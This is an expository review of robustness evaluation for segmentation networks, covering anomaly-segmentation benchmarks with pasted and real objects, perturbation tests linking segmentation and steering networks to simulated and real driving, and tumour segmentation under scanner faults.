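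A pasted object has a sharper outline than a photographed one. In the overlay formula, a solid object has an opacity of 1, and the mask M jumps from 1 to 0 at its edge. If the object has a grey value of 180 and the road 80, the step of 100 falls between two neighbouring pixels, whereas a lens would spread it over several. Blum and colleagues soften the mask to make this change more gradual. For example, mask values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 across the edge give grey values of 180, 155, 130, 105 and 80.

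For the FS Web images, they also shift the object's brightness towards that of the pixels it covers, match its colours to the street's, and add colour noise. In June 2019 they added motion blur, blur that depends on the object's position in the image, and a glow that imitates overexposure.

A method can score well by detecting visible editing instead of the unknown object. It would then fail on a real sheep, which has no cut edge and has the same lighting as the road. Comparing AP on the FS Web sets from March and June 2019, as shown in the table, suggests that methods did detect the editing.

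| Method | FS Web, March | FS Web, June | FS Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, several layers | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |
| Embedding density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 50.4 | 36.5 | 3.5 |
| Extra "void" class | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 52.1 | 54.7 | 9.8 |

The methods in the first three rows compare the network's internal features with those common in Cityscapes, and flag unusual ones. They lost between a quarter and a half of their AP when the blending improved, and the best method in March compared poorly with the others by June. The objects also changed, but harder objects should have lowered the other two scores too, and those rose slightly. Blum and colleagues conclude that the feature-based methods are sensitive to visual appearance.

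In FS Static, the organisers add synthetic fog to some images so that nobody can find the pasted object by subtracting the original Cityscapes photograph. According to their description, the fog covers only the street, not the object. This may provide a new clue, because a sharp object in a foggy street is easy to pick out, whether or not the network can recognise it.

Training can also teach a method to recognise pasting. Many developers paste objects from COCO into Cityscapes images and train the network to give those objects high anomaly scores. Yan and Elger say that methods trained this way dominate FS Static because its objects are pasted too. PEBAL, one such method, has an AP of 92.1 on the public FS Static images and 58.8 on the real photographs of Lost & Found. Yan and Elger's own method, which needs no such training, scores 65.4 on FS Static and 75.0 on Lost & Found. The smaller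 objects in Lost & Found explain part of PEBAL's drop, but they can't explain why the ranking of the two methods reverses.

In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue that pasted COCO objects teach a network to react to unfamiliar texture, so it misses familiar objects in dangerous places, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They cut objects out of Cityscapes scenes and moved them onto the road, and people removed the implausible results. Adding over 6,000 of these images to the training set raised AP from 92.1 to 94.1 on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs. The gain is consistent with their argument, but the moved objects still have cut edges, and more training images of any kind might also have helped.

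### Real photographs and whole objects

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses real photographs instead of pasted objects. Its RoadAnomaly21 set has 100 photographs from the internet showing animals, unusual vehicles and other objects that Cityscapes lacks, anywhere in the picture. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of things lying on the road, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, some of them at night or in snow. Evaluation on RoadObstacle21 covers only the road surface. The images are public, but the organisers withhold the labels.

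AP values from different collections aren't comparable, because a method that scores pixels at random has an AP equal to the object's share of the evaluated pixels. That share is about 14% for RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% for RoadObstacle21. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes, has an AP of 20.0% on the first set and 20.9% on the second. These values are about 1.4 times chance on RoadAnomaly21 and more than sixty times chance on RoadObstacle21.

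Pixel scores also favour large objects. Suppose a method finds one object of 10,000 pixels perfectly but misses four objects of 100 pixels each. Its pixel recall is still 96% and its pixel F1 is 0.98. FPR95 would not reveal the misses either, because it allows 5% of object pixels to be missed and the four small objects contain only 4%.

Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. For each real object they compute an adjusted overlap:

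sIoU = |K ∩ P| / |(K ∪ P) without the pixels of other real objects|

K is the object and P is every predicted region that touches it. The adjustment matters when one prediction covers two neighbours. If two objects of 100 pixels each lie 10 pixels apart and a single region of 210 pixels covers both and the gap, the ordinary IoU for each is 100/210, or 0.48. The sIoU is 100/110, or 0.91. A car has to avoid both objects anyway, so it hardly matters that the method merged them. (For users who do need to separate them, RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) adds labels for individual objects to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Lost & Found.)

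An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if the share of its pixels on real objects does not exceed the same threshold. Object-level F1 combines these counts at each of eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75, and the scores are then averaged. In the example with five objects, one hit, four misses and no false alarms give an F1 of 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33.

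Methods that differ greatly at pixel level can score almost the same at object level. On RoadObstacle21, SynBoost had an AP of 70.3 and an FPR95 of 3.1%, while road inpainting had 52.6 and 47.1%. Their object-level F1 scores were 40.4 and 40.2. At a threshold of 0.5, road inpainting missed fewer obstacles (131 of 388, against 185) but raised more false alarms (586, against 363).

The object-level scores are somewhat inflated because they depend on a cut-off for the anomaly score, which the benchmark sets using the test labels. By default, it uses the cut-off that gives the best pixel F1, which a car on the road couldn't determine without labels.

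Chan and colleagues warn that the scores do not guarantee safety, because the photographs do not come close to covering every possible object. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks lack variety in weather and driving scenes, and introduces the ComsAmy benchmark to provide that variety.

### The leading methods in 2026

The best method of 2021, which trained the network to be uncertain on objects from COCO, had an AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21 and 85.1 on RoadObstacle21. Several methods in the comparison Mu and colleagues published in July 2026 have an AP above 90 on both. Each cell gives AP, then FPR95 in per cent.

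| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | FS Lost & Found | FS Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 | 98.0 / 0.04 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.20 | 74.8 / 2.7 | 95.8 / 0.30 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | – | – |
| OoDDINO | 85.6 / 7.7 | 94.5 / 0.05 | – | – |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.30 | 93.6 / 0.54 | – |

No method leads on every dataset. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found but far behind on RoadAnomaly21. LARAD leads UNO by 0.3 points on the 100 photographs of RoadAnomaly21, which is too small a difference to matter, and UNO has the lower FPR95. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which helps less with very small, isolated obstacles.

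The Fishyscapes columns are weaker evidence than the other two. Several figures in the same comparison match Yan and Elger's results for the public validation images, so these columns probably don't come from the hidden test set. Developers can tune their methods to the public images.

An FPR95 of 0.07% is a substantial improvement even for rare objects. In the example with 1,000 object pixels in a million, it would reduce false alarms from 19,980 to 699 and raise precision from 4.5% to 58%.

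Object-level scores have improved too, but they remain much lower. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an F1 of 48.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 70.1 on RoadObstacle21 for its method, VL-Anomaly. The best method of 2021 reached 34.5 and 54.2. Rankings also depend on the score used. ContMAV, introduced in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), ranked first on SegmentMeIfYouCan for FPR95 and object-level F1, but fourth for AP and sixth for sIoU.

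### Good segmentation and good warnings

A network can label familiar objects well and still fail to flag unfamiliar ones. In *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation*, Hariat, Laurent and colleagues (2023) report mIoU next to the anomaly scores, so readers can compare the two abilities. Their program, Robusta, generates a street scene from a map of labels. To create unknown objects, they add foreign shapes to the map, label them as cars, and have Robusta generate the whole image. The objects therefore have no cut-and-paste edges, although generated images may have other flaws that a network could learn to recognise.

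They used these images to train a separate network, Obsnet, that predicts where the segmentation network is wrong. The table shows results on StreetHazards, a set of computer-generated street images with 13 familiar classes, whose test images also contain 250 kinds of unknown object.

| Method | mIoU | ROC area | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 53.9 | 86.6 | 6.9 | 35.7 |
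| BatchEnsemble | 56.2 | 88.2 | 7.6 | 32.9 |
| Obsnet | 53.9 | 95.0 | 10.6 | 16.7 |
| Obsnet with Robusta images | 53.9 | 96.3 | 15.6 | 14.8 |

The mIoU is the same in three rows because they use the same segmentation network. Obsnet changes only the anomaly score, which doesn't affect mIoU. The mIoU measures whether pixels of the familiar classes have the right label, whereas the ROC area measures whether unknown pixels tend to have higher anomaly scores than familiar ones. BatchEnsemble, which combines several slightly different networks, is the best of the four at segmentation but much worse than Obsnet at flagging unknown objects.

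Even a ROC area of 96.3 comes with an AP of only 15.6. On BDD Anomaly, a set of real photographs, a network trained directly on Robusta's images to separate unknown from familiar pixels had a higher ROC area than the highest class probability (93.0 versus 85.2) but a lower AP (2.5 versus 4.5).

This can happen because AP depends mostly on the pixels with the highest anomaly scores. Suppose that in the image with 1,000 object pixels, 2,000 background pixels score higher than every object pixel and the rest score lower. Those 2,000 are 0.2% of the background, so the ROC area is still 0.998. But to flag the whole object, the method also has to flag all 2,000, so its precision is only 33%.

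Hariat and colleagues also used Robusta to prepare a segmentation network for corruptions. They added painted scenes with road signs and cyclists in odd places to the Cityscapes training set. mIoU is the appropriate score here because the classes are still familiar. It rose from 40.9 to 43.5 on Cityscapes images with the standard corruptions and from 76.5 to 78.4 on clean images, so most of the gain reflects a better network overall. With corruptions, the network kept 55% of its clean score, up only from 53%.

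## Thirty-two perturbations, a segmentation network and a simulated car

A lower score on perturbed images matters to a carmaker only if the car drives worse as a result. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied the same perturbations to two networks, one that segments street images and one that steers a simulated car. Snow barely lowered the segmentation network's IoU, but in one simulator it made the car leave the road in most runs. The two networks have almost nothing in common, so this result doesn't show that IoU is a poor guide to driving.

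### From 38 perturbations to 32

The researchers searched two databases, found 2,943 papers and ranked them by citations and date. They read the papers in that order, listing every perturbation, and stopped when ten in a row had added no new ones. The final list had 38 perturbations from 20 sources. Many are among the fifteen standard corruptions. Others are artificial patterns, such as black blots (splatter), black rectangles (cutout) and zigzag lines. Sample pairing blends two regions of the same image, and false colour swaps or inverts the colour channels.

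Six perturbations then dropped out.

| Removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| Shear, rotation, reflection | Even a person might not know where to steer |
| CycleGAN, a network that redraws images in another style | Works only on images like those in its own training set |
| Style transfer | Unrealistic textures and colours |
| Zoom blur | Too slow |

Michaelis and colleagues had used style transfer only for training. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds per image, while the faster simulator produces a new image every 33.3 milliseconds. With zoom blur, the car would steer by outdated images, and the delay might make it crash.

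For the segmentation network, the authors also dropped scaling and shifting, which left 30 perturbations. They considered it infeasible to move the labels with the image, but shifting labels is easy. If the image moves d pixels to the right, the new label at column u is the old label at column u − d, and the evaluator ignores the first d columns, which have no label. Kamann and Rother had adjusted their labels for lens distortion in 2019. The segmentation test still included elastic distortion, which also moves pixels.

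The driving test kept scaling and shifting, although shifting can change the correct answer here too. If the car is in the middle of its lane and the image is shifted to the right, the lane appears too far to the right, as if the car had drifted left. A network that works properly would then steer right and leave the lane. Shifting led to the lowest success rate in one simulator, 20%, but some of those failures may have been correct responses to a misleading image.

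To set the severities, the authors increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. They took the setting just below that point as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. Unlike in the standard corruption set, the same criterion therefore determines every perturbation's maximum. But the authors judged the images themselves, whereas Hu and colleagues tested about 2,000 people to find such limits. Understanding a street scene also takes less detail than tracing the edge of a kerb.

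### SegFormer on rendered streets

The segmentation network was SegFormer, and the images came from Virtual KITTI, which recreates five KITTI driving scenes in a game engine. Lambertenghi and his co-authors trained SegFormer on three scenes in clear weather and tested it on a fourth.

The mIoU was 0.66 on clean images. Averaged over the five severities, it fell to 0.41 under impulse noise and under sample pairing, and to 0.43 under Gaussian noise, but was 0.64 under snow and 0.66 under zigzag lines. Kamann and Rother found that snow was among the more harmful corruptions, so either the snow here was milder or SegFormer is more robust to it than their networks were.

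The top severities do not seem equally strong. SegFormer's mIoU was 0.23 under the strongest Gaussian noise but 0.65 under the strongest brightness change. The authors probably stopped raising the brightness well before the point where a person could no longer see anything, although SegFormer may be able to cope with brightness up to that point.

Equal steps in a setting don't do equal harm either. Fog gave an mIoU of 0.67 at its least harmful severity, 0.29 at its most harmful, and 0.56 on average. The other three scores must therefore average about 0.61, so one step causes most of the loss.

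### The correct label under a black patch

Splatter and cutout hide parts of the scene completely. The covered pixels keep their original labels, so a pixel of a black rectangle in front of a car still counts as car. Such pixels could instead have been relabelled as something other than car, or left out of the score.

The choice can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels and a black rectangle hides 300 of them. Network A labels only the 700 visible pixels as car, while network B labels all 1,000.

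| Rule for the covered pixels | IoU of A | IoU of B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the label "car" | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Relabel as "not car" | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Leave out | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Keeping the covered pixels' label suits driving, while relabelling them suits a system that has to detect dirt on its own lens. Leaving them out isolates the patch's effect on the output elsewhere in the image, which Rosenfeld and colleagues studied with their elephant.

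Under cutout, SegFormer's mIoU fell from 0.66 to 0.60 at the most harmful severity, a loss of 9%. The same loss would result if the rectangles covered 9% of the correctly labelled pixels of every class, the network mislabelled all of them, and nothing else changed. It would also result if the network guessed most covered pixels correctly from their surroundings but made new errors elsewhere. Separate scores for covered and uncovered pixels would distinguish the two cases.

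Sample pairing raises the same problem less visibly. If the program blends a piece of sky over the road at an opacity of 0.8, the result looks mostly like sky but is still labelled road, so a network that predicts sky there loses points. Sample pairing produced the lowest mIoU in the test, 0.20, and incorrect labels may be part of the reason.

### The same perturbations on a simulated road

DAVE-2, a small network design from 2016, turns a camera image directly into a steering command, without labelling pixels or drawing boxes. The version in this study also controls the throttle. The simulator applies these commands to the car and renders the next image for the network. In this closed loop, each error changes the next image, so small errors can build up, or the network can correct them.

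The authors trained one DAVE-2 network in the Udacity simulator and another in the Donkey Car simulator, which models a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car. Each network drove ten roads at five severities of each perturbation. That makes 50 runs per perturbation, so one run changes the success rate by 2 percentage points. A run fails if the car leaves its lane or takes more than 200 seconds.

| Perturbation | SegFormer, mIoU | DAVE-2 in Udacity, success | DAVE-2 in Donkey Car, success |
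|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Sample pairing | 0.41 | 54% | 90% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Cutout | 0.64 | 84% | 66% |
| Splatter | 0.65 | 58% | 66% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

The two simulators often gave different results. Snow caused 35 failures in Udacity and two in Donkey Car, while contrast was much more harmful in Donkey Car. Over the 31 settings that both tasks share (counting higher and lower saturation separately), the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.30 between the two success rates. The authors suspect that physics explains the difference, because Udacity simulates the grip of the wheels and Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. But each simulator also had its own scenery and trained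 network, and either could explain the difference.

The correlation between SegFormer's mIoU and the success rate is about 0.09 for Udacity and −0.15 for Donkey Car. This doesn't show that IoU fails to predict driving, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 have different designs, training images, test images and tasks. Snow may have been harmless to SegFormer because SegFormer was pretrained on a large image collection, and harmful to DAVE-2 because DAVE-2 was trained only on one simulator in clear weather. Even the results for two copies of the same driving design agree little with each other, so a weak correlation with an unrelated network is unsurprising.

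Success rates also don't show how the car drove. Under Poisson noise, another name for shot noise, every Udacity run succeeded, but the average time per run fell from 97 to 50 seconds. The car was driving almost twice as fast, and its position in the lane was less steady. In Donkey Car, higher saturation slowed the car instead. It caused 27 failures, in all of which the car ran out of time without leaving its lane. Each of these counts as one failure, the same as leaving the road, which is more dangerous.

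### An experiment that could link IoU to driving

To find out whether IoU predicts driving, researchers would need a car that steers by the segmentation maps themselves.

1. Train a segmentation network, and a driving program that receives only its maps and the car's speed and route.
2. Let the car drive many routes in a simulator with a perturbation on every camera image. Save the images and the simulator's exact labels.
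3. For each perturbation and severity, compute the mIoU on the saved images and the success rate on the routes.
4. Repeat this with other segmentation networks and at least one other driving program, changing one part at a time.

If mIoU then correlated strongly with driving success, it would be a useful substitute for the simulated drive. A weak correlation would be evidence against using it that way, because the segmentation maps would be the car's only information about the road.

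Most of the parts already exist. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) built such a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but didn't perturb the images. With a segmentation network trained on 6,400 finely labelled images and 14 classes, the car completed 50% of its drives. With only six classes and 1,600 coarsely labelled images, it completed 58%, although the labels would have taken about 50 hours to make instead of 7,500. When they gave the driving program perfect segmentation maps, cutting the classes from 14 to six or seven again helped slightly, but cutting them to five caused many failures. A few classes are therefore essential for driving, but mIoU weights the fence and pedestrian classes equally.

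*Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) describes a similar weakness in lane detection. The usual accuracy score weights all visible lane lines equally. A network that misses the left line of the car's own lane but finds the left line of the neighbouring lane scores the same as one that does the reverse. But in the first case, the steering software may mistake the neighbouring lane's line for the car's own and pull the car to the left.

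For detection, Schreier, Renz and colleagues did hold the rest of the car fixed in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023). They put 16 detectors in turn into the same driving system in CARLA and let each drive 36 routes of about 1.5 km. AP had a correlation of 0.805 with the driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, and 0.903 with the number of collisions. Weighting nearby objects more heavily in the AP raised the correlation with collisions to 0.955. Computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, compared with three days for the drives.

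AP thus predicted driving performance well in that system, but the result doesn't carry over directly to perturbed camera images. The detectors used unperturbed data from a laser scanner, and all 16 worked with the same planning software. Eight were half-trained versions of the other eight, which widens the range of scores and probably strengthens the correlation.

### One network, offline and in a real car

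Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the same network on recorded images and in a moving car. They trained a DAVE-2-style network to steer a Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. In the offline test, they perturbed a recording of the street and measured how much the steering commands differed from those for the clean recording. They then perturbed the live camera images while the car drove at 20 km/h, starting at the highest of five severities and trying lower ones only after a failure.

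The offline error had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road, so it predicts failure only roughly. Pasted objects had a fairly small average offline error of 0.25, yet the car failed by steering too sharply at three severities. Simulated raindrops on the lens had an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route at the highest severity.

None of the five pairings of perturbation and severity that ranked worst offline was among the five worst on the road. This is weaker evidence against the offline ranking than it seems, because each pairing apparently had only one run on the road, so its failure rate is either 0 or 100%. Many pairings then tie at 100%, and any choice of five among them is arbitrary.

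The driving test left out fog because the program needed 288 milliseconds per image and the limit was 33. The car would have travelled 1.6 metres in those 288 milliseconds. Unless somebody writes faster code, a test in a moving car therefore leaves out some of the conditions that matter most.

This study compares steering errors with driving, so it still doesn't test IoU. Research on clean images suggests that how well an offline score predicts driving depends heavily on the type of score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that the distance between a simulated car's planned path and the recorded one had no significant correlation with the car's driving score. A score computed by simulating the consequences of the planned path had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score, though over only eight systems. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable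 Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, found even weaker links between offline errors and simulated driving than earlier studies had. They improved the correlation by more than 13% with a score based on the network's uncertainty.

An offline test can even miss a complete loss of vision. According to *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), some planners tested on nuScenes recordings perform almost as well when their cameras go blank, and a simple network that receives only the car's own motion can match them. Such planners would appear almost perfectly robust to fog in a perturbation test on those recordings. Researchers have since begun to build closed-loop benchmarks with perturbed images, such as Bench2Drive-Robust.

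### Retraining with perturbed images

In the 2025 study, the authors also used the perturbations for training. They applied them at the highest severity to another clear-weather Virtual KITTI scene and trained SegFormer on the perturbed images for one more pass. They then tested it on the original test scene, which Virtual KITTI provides in six conditions.

| Condition | mIoU before | mIoU after | Gain |
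|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.663 | 0.718 | 0.055 |
| Morning | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.042 |
| Overcast | 0.669 | 0.707 | 0.038 |
| Sunset | 0.685 | 0.748 | 0.063 |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 0.155 |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 0.265 |

Unlike the original network, the retrained one has seen both perturbed images and a new scene, but the authors compared it only with the original. A proper control would have had the same extra training on the new scene without perturbations. The rise on clear images suggests that the new scene matters, since adding a scene is an obvious way to improve a network that has seen only three.

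The table still allows a rough estimate of the two effects. In the four mild conditions the gain is 0.04 to 0.06. If the new scene alone adds that much in every condition, the perturbations account for about 0.10 of the gain in fog and 0.21 of the gain in rain. As a share of the score on clear images, mIoU rose from 55% to 72% in fog and from 58% to 91% in rain. Some real gain in robustness is therefore likely, but the new scene could have helped more in bad weather than in good, and only the missing control could rule this out.

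The result for rain is more impressive than the result for fog, because the training perturbations included a filter similar to the fog in the test but did not include rain.

The authors also retrained DAVE-2 with perturbed images on two new roads in Udacity. A conventional controller that knew the exact course of the road supplied the correct commands. On the test roads, the success rate rose from 14% to 57% in the simulator's fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 64% to 78% in clear weather, but the car became less steady in its lane in most conditions. Here too, the authors did not train a comparison network on the new roads without perturbations.

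The paper's largest reported gain is from 5% to 85%, under a dark sky, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The paper lists seven failures for the original network in that condition. In all the other rows, the success rate and the number of failures fit a total of 14 roads, and seven failures on 14 roads would be a success rate of 50%.

The real-car study of 2026 has a better comparison. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco added one perturbed copy of each training image to the original set, so the retraining included no new scenes. They then waited for real bad conditions: a wet road, mud on the windscreen, low sun and raindrops. Each network drove the street three times in each condition. The retrained network completed all 12 runs and the original completed one. The sample is small, and training and testing took place on the same street, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due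 to chance. The retrained network had not been trained on the real conditions, but its training perturbations included artificial raindrops, glare and blots.

### Moving rain and targeted masks

The software from the 2025 study was released as PerturbationDrive and extended that September. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2025) describes two additions, moving overlays and masks that depend on the network under test, but reports no new robustness scores.

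The overlays are video clips of rain, snow, smoke or birds in front of a green screen. The software makes the green pixels transparent and lays the rest over the camera images, frame by frame and in order. For water on the lens, it tracks each droplet's position, size and speed and updates them every frame, so the droplets drift down the image.

In a closed loop, the way droplets move between frames affects the result. If a program scatters new droplets at random in every frame, a droplet that hides a pedestrian is gone a thirtieth of a second later. A droplet that takes two seconds to slide past hides the pedestrian for 60 frames in a row, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. Random droplets could therefore make a car look safer than it is, even if they cover as much of each image as sliding ones.

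The masks can confine a perturbation to the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. The software finds these parts with GradCAM, which uses the network's gradients to estimate how much each region contributes to the result. It then applies the usual overlay formula with the fully perturbed image as the overlay, so everything outside the mask stays unchanged. The user can instead choose the least influential pixels, or the same number at random.

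Running all three versions makes the test more informative. If blurring the most influential tenth of the pixels does far more harm than blurring a random tenth, the map has probably identified regions that the network relies on. If the harm is equal, the map is of little use. But because the mask depends on the network, two networks receive different test images. One might score lower because its influential region happens to contain the road, so this test compares networks less fairly than a fixed set of images would.

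The software can also search for combinations of road, perturbation and severity that make a car fail. To guide the search, Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 perturbations by how often they made DAVE-2 fail in 2,450 simulated drives. The search works best if perturbations ranked close together do similar harm. The ranking may not fit another network, given how poorly the two simulators agreed in the earlier study.

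### Choosing the training perturbations by their damage

In *Perturbation-Aware Diffusion-Guided Hybrid Segmentation for Robust and Annotation-Efficient Plant Stress Phenotyping*, Chaurakoti and Kar (2026) used a perturbation test to decide what to train on. Their networks outline diseased areas in photographs of plants. They perturbed the images in 18 ways and ranked the perturbations by how much each lowered mIoU. They then retrained the networks, giving the most harmful perturbations the highest priority, and repeated the test. The table shows how far one network, a DeepLabv3+ with an added step that refines its outlines, fell below its clean score in each test.

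| Perturbation | Priority in retraining | Loss in mIoU before | Loss in mIoU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Very high | 0.259 | 0.079 |
| Fog | Very high | 0.082 | 0.001 |
| Blocks cut out of the image | High | 0.059 | 0.033 |
| Shadow | High | 0.033 | 0.007 |
| Noise | Medium | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Motion blur | Low | 0.008 | 0.007 |

This is a sensible way to improve a network for known conditions, such as training it on fog if growers will use it in fog. The score on clean images also rose slightly, from 0.707 to 0.717.

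But the second test is no longer independent, which is why Michaelis and colleagues ban training on the test corruptions. In the first test, the loss of 0.082 in fog gave some indication of how the network might handle other conditions it hadn't been trained on. After retraining, the fog score mainly measures how well the network has learned the output of one fog program. Real fog, or a program that makes fog thicken with distance, might still reduce its accuracy considerably. Pettersen and Zhu's retraining had the same weakness.

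Choosing perturbations by how much damage they do makes the problem worse, because it uses up the most informative tests. The low-priority perturbations, such as elastic distortion and mirror images, barely reduced the network's performance to begin with, so they can't show whether retraining made it more robust in general.

A developer can avoid this by dividing the perturbations into two groups before the first test, with some harmful ones in each. The developer then uses one group to guide the training and saves the other for the final test. Similar perturbations, such as Gaussian and speckle noise, have to go into the same group.

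Chaurakoti and Kar ran a more independent test, on two other plant collections without further training. The best mIoU was 0.519 for rust on wheat and 0.109 for telling crops from weeds. The crop result is little evidence of robustness or the lack of it, because the task is different. The wheat result is weaker than it looks, because rust covers little of each image. If the mean includes the background class, as it usually does, a network that found no rust would score nearly 0.5. There are no matching scores from before the retraining, so we can't tell whether it helped on either collection.

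## Medical segmentation under scanner and image faults

A perturbation test for hospital software should use faults that the scanner in question can produce, because these can differ from camera faults. Dirt on a camera lens spoils only the part of the picture behind it, but a medical scanner computes its images from indirect measurements, so one bad measurement can put stripes across the whole image.

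Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model*, tested a network that outlines head and neck tumours for radiotherapy. They added six kinds of image fault to the test images. Two of these caused most of the drop in performance, and both imitate the effects of a type of scanner that didn't make the test images.

### Six faults in PET and CT scans

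The scans came from 524 patients with throat cancer in HECKTOR 2022, a public collection from nine hospitals and research centres in Europe and North America. Each patient had two kinds of scan. Computed tomography (CT) measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where the body takes up a radioactive sugar, and tumours usually take up a lot of it. The network, a 3D U-Net, receives both scans and labels each voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) as background, primary tumour or cancerous lymph node. Schanne and colleagues trained five copies of the network on different parts of the data from 474 patients, then tested their averaged output on the other 50.

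On clean scans, the median Dice (the F1 score computed on voxels) was 0.77 for primary tumours and 0.70 for lymph nodes. The means were lower (0.68 and 0.61), partly because the network missed the primary tumour completely in four patients and the nodes in five.

The researchers then applied six faults with TorchIO, an open-source library for medical images. They applied each fault at three severities to the CT and PET scans separately, which gave 36 variants per patient.

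| Fault | Change in the image | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Every voxel gets a random error | Weak signal at the detector |
| Blur | Fine detail disappears | Low resolution |
| Motion | The body appears in several positions at once | The patient moves during the scan |
| Ghosting | Faint copies of the anatomy appear at regular intervals | Breathing or pulsing blood during an MRI scan |
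| Bias field | Brightness drifts slowly across the image | Uneven magnetic field in an MRI scanner |
| Spike noise | Stripes cross the whole image | Bad values in the raw data of an MRI scan |

Blur, ghosting and motion each lowered the median Dice by less than 0.05, for both kinds of tumour and on either scan. Spike noise and the bias field degraded the segmentation most, especially for lymph nodes. They sometimes erased a tumour from the output or broke it into small islands.

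Spike noise can't occur in a CT or PET scanner. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) records the strengths of many wave patterns, and a computer adds the waves together to form the image. One false value adds one wave to every voxel:

x' = x + A cos(2πk·r + φ)

Here r is the position of the voxel, k sets the direction and spacing of the stripes, φ shifts them, and A is their strength. TorchIO's documentation for *RandomSpike* describes the fault as an MRI artefact. By default, the spike is between one and three times the strongest value in the raw data. That value normally represents the image's average brightness, so the stripes are at least that strong. If Schanne and colleagues stayed near the default, the network's failure isn't surprising.

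The bias field has a rough counterpart in CT, where dense tissue filters out the lower-energy X-rays and makes the middle of the body look too dark. The bias-field result may therefore have some relevance to real CT scans, but the spike-noise result has very little.

Training may also explain part of the difference between the faults. The researchers randomly added noise, smoothing and brightness changes to the CT scans during training, but not stripes or a bias field. This can't be the whole explanation, because ghosting was also absent from training yet did little harm.

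A small median loss doesn't rule out severe failures, because up to 24 of the 50 patients could lose their whole outline without affecting the median. Strong motion in the PET scan sometimes created bright spots that looked like cancerous nodes. The team counted motion among the three most damaging faults when it selected images for doctors to judge.

### Two oncologists grade the outlines

Two radiation oncologists, with 12 and 17 years of experience, graded the outlines from 1 (unusable) to 5 (fully acceptable). A grade of 3 or more counted as usable, although outlines graded 3 still needed some changes.

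| Usable outlines | Clean scans (32 patients) | Perturbed scans (18 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary tumour | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| Lymph nodes | 73.4% | 27.9% |

The fall for lymph nodes agrees with the Dice results. But the two columns come from different patients, so the comparison lacks the main advantage of a perturbation test, that only the fault changes. The second column also covers only three patients for each combination of fault and scan type, and their scans all have faults chosen for the damage they do. Schanne and colleagues therefore treat its figures as a lower limit for what a clinic would see.

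Dice agreed only moderately with the oncologists' grades, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 for primary tumours and 0.5 for nodes. Some outlines with an adequate Dice were unacceptable, for example because they crossed into a critical organ. In radiotherapy, a node missing from the segmentation may receive too little radiation, while a slightly rough edge may not affect the treatment.

### Why small lesions lose more Dice

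Missing the same number of pixels lowers the Dice score much more for a small object than for a large one. Suppose a network misses 50 pixels of a lesion that covers 100, with no false positives. Its Dice score is 2 × 50 / (50 + 100), or 0.67. If it misses 50 pixels of an organ that covers 10,000, the score is 2 × 9,950 / (9,950 + 10,000), or 0.997.

Errors along the edge have a similar effect. If both objects are round and the network draws each outline one pixel inside the true edge, the lesion's radius shrinks from 5.6 to 4.6 pixels and the organ's from 56.4 to 55.4.

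| Object | Dice with 50 pixels missed | Dice with the outline one pixel too small |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, 100 pixels | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Organ, 10,000 pixels | 0.997 | 0.98 |

A fault that shifts every edge by a pixel would therefore look harmless in a test on livers and serious in a test on lymph nodes.

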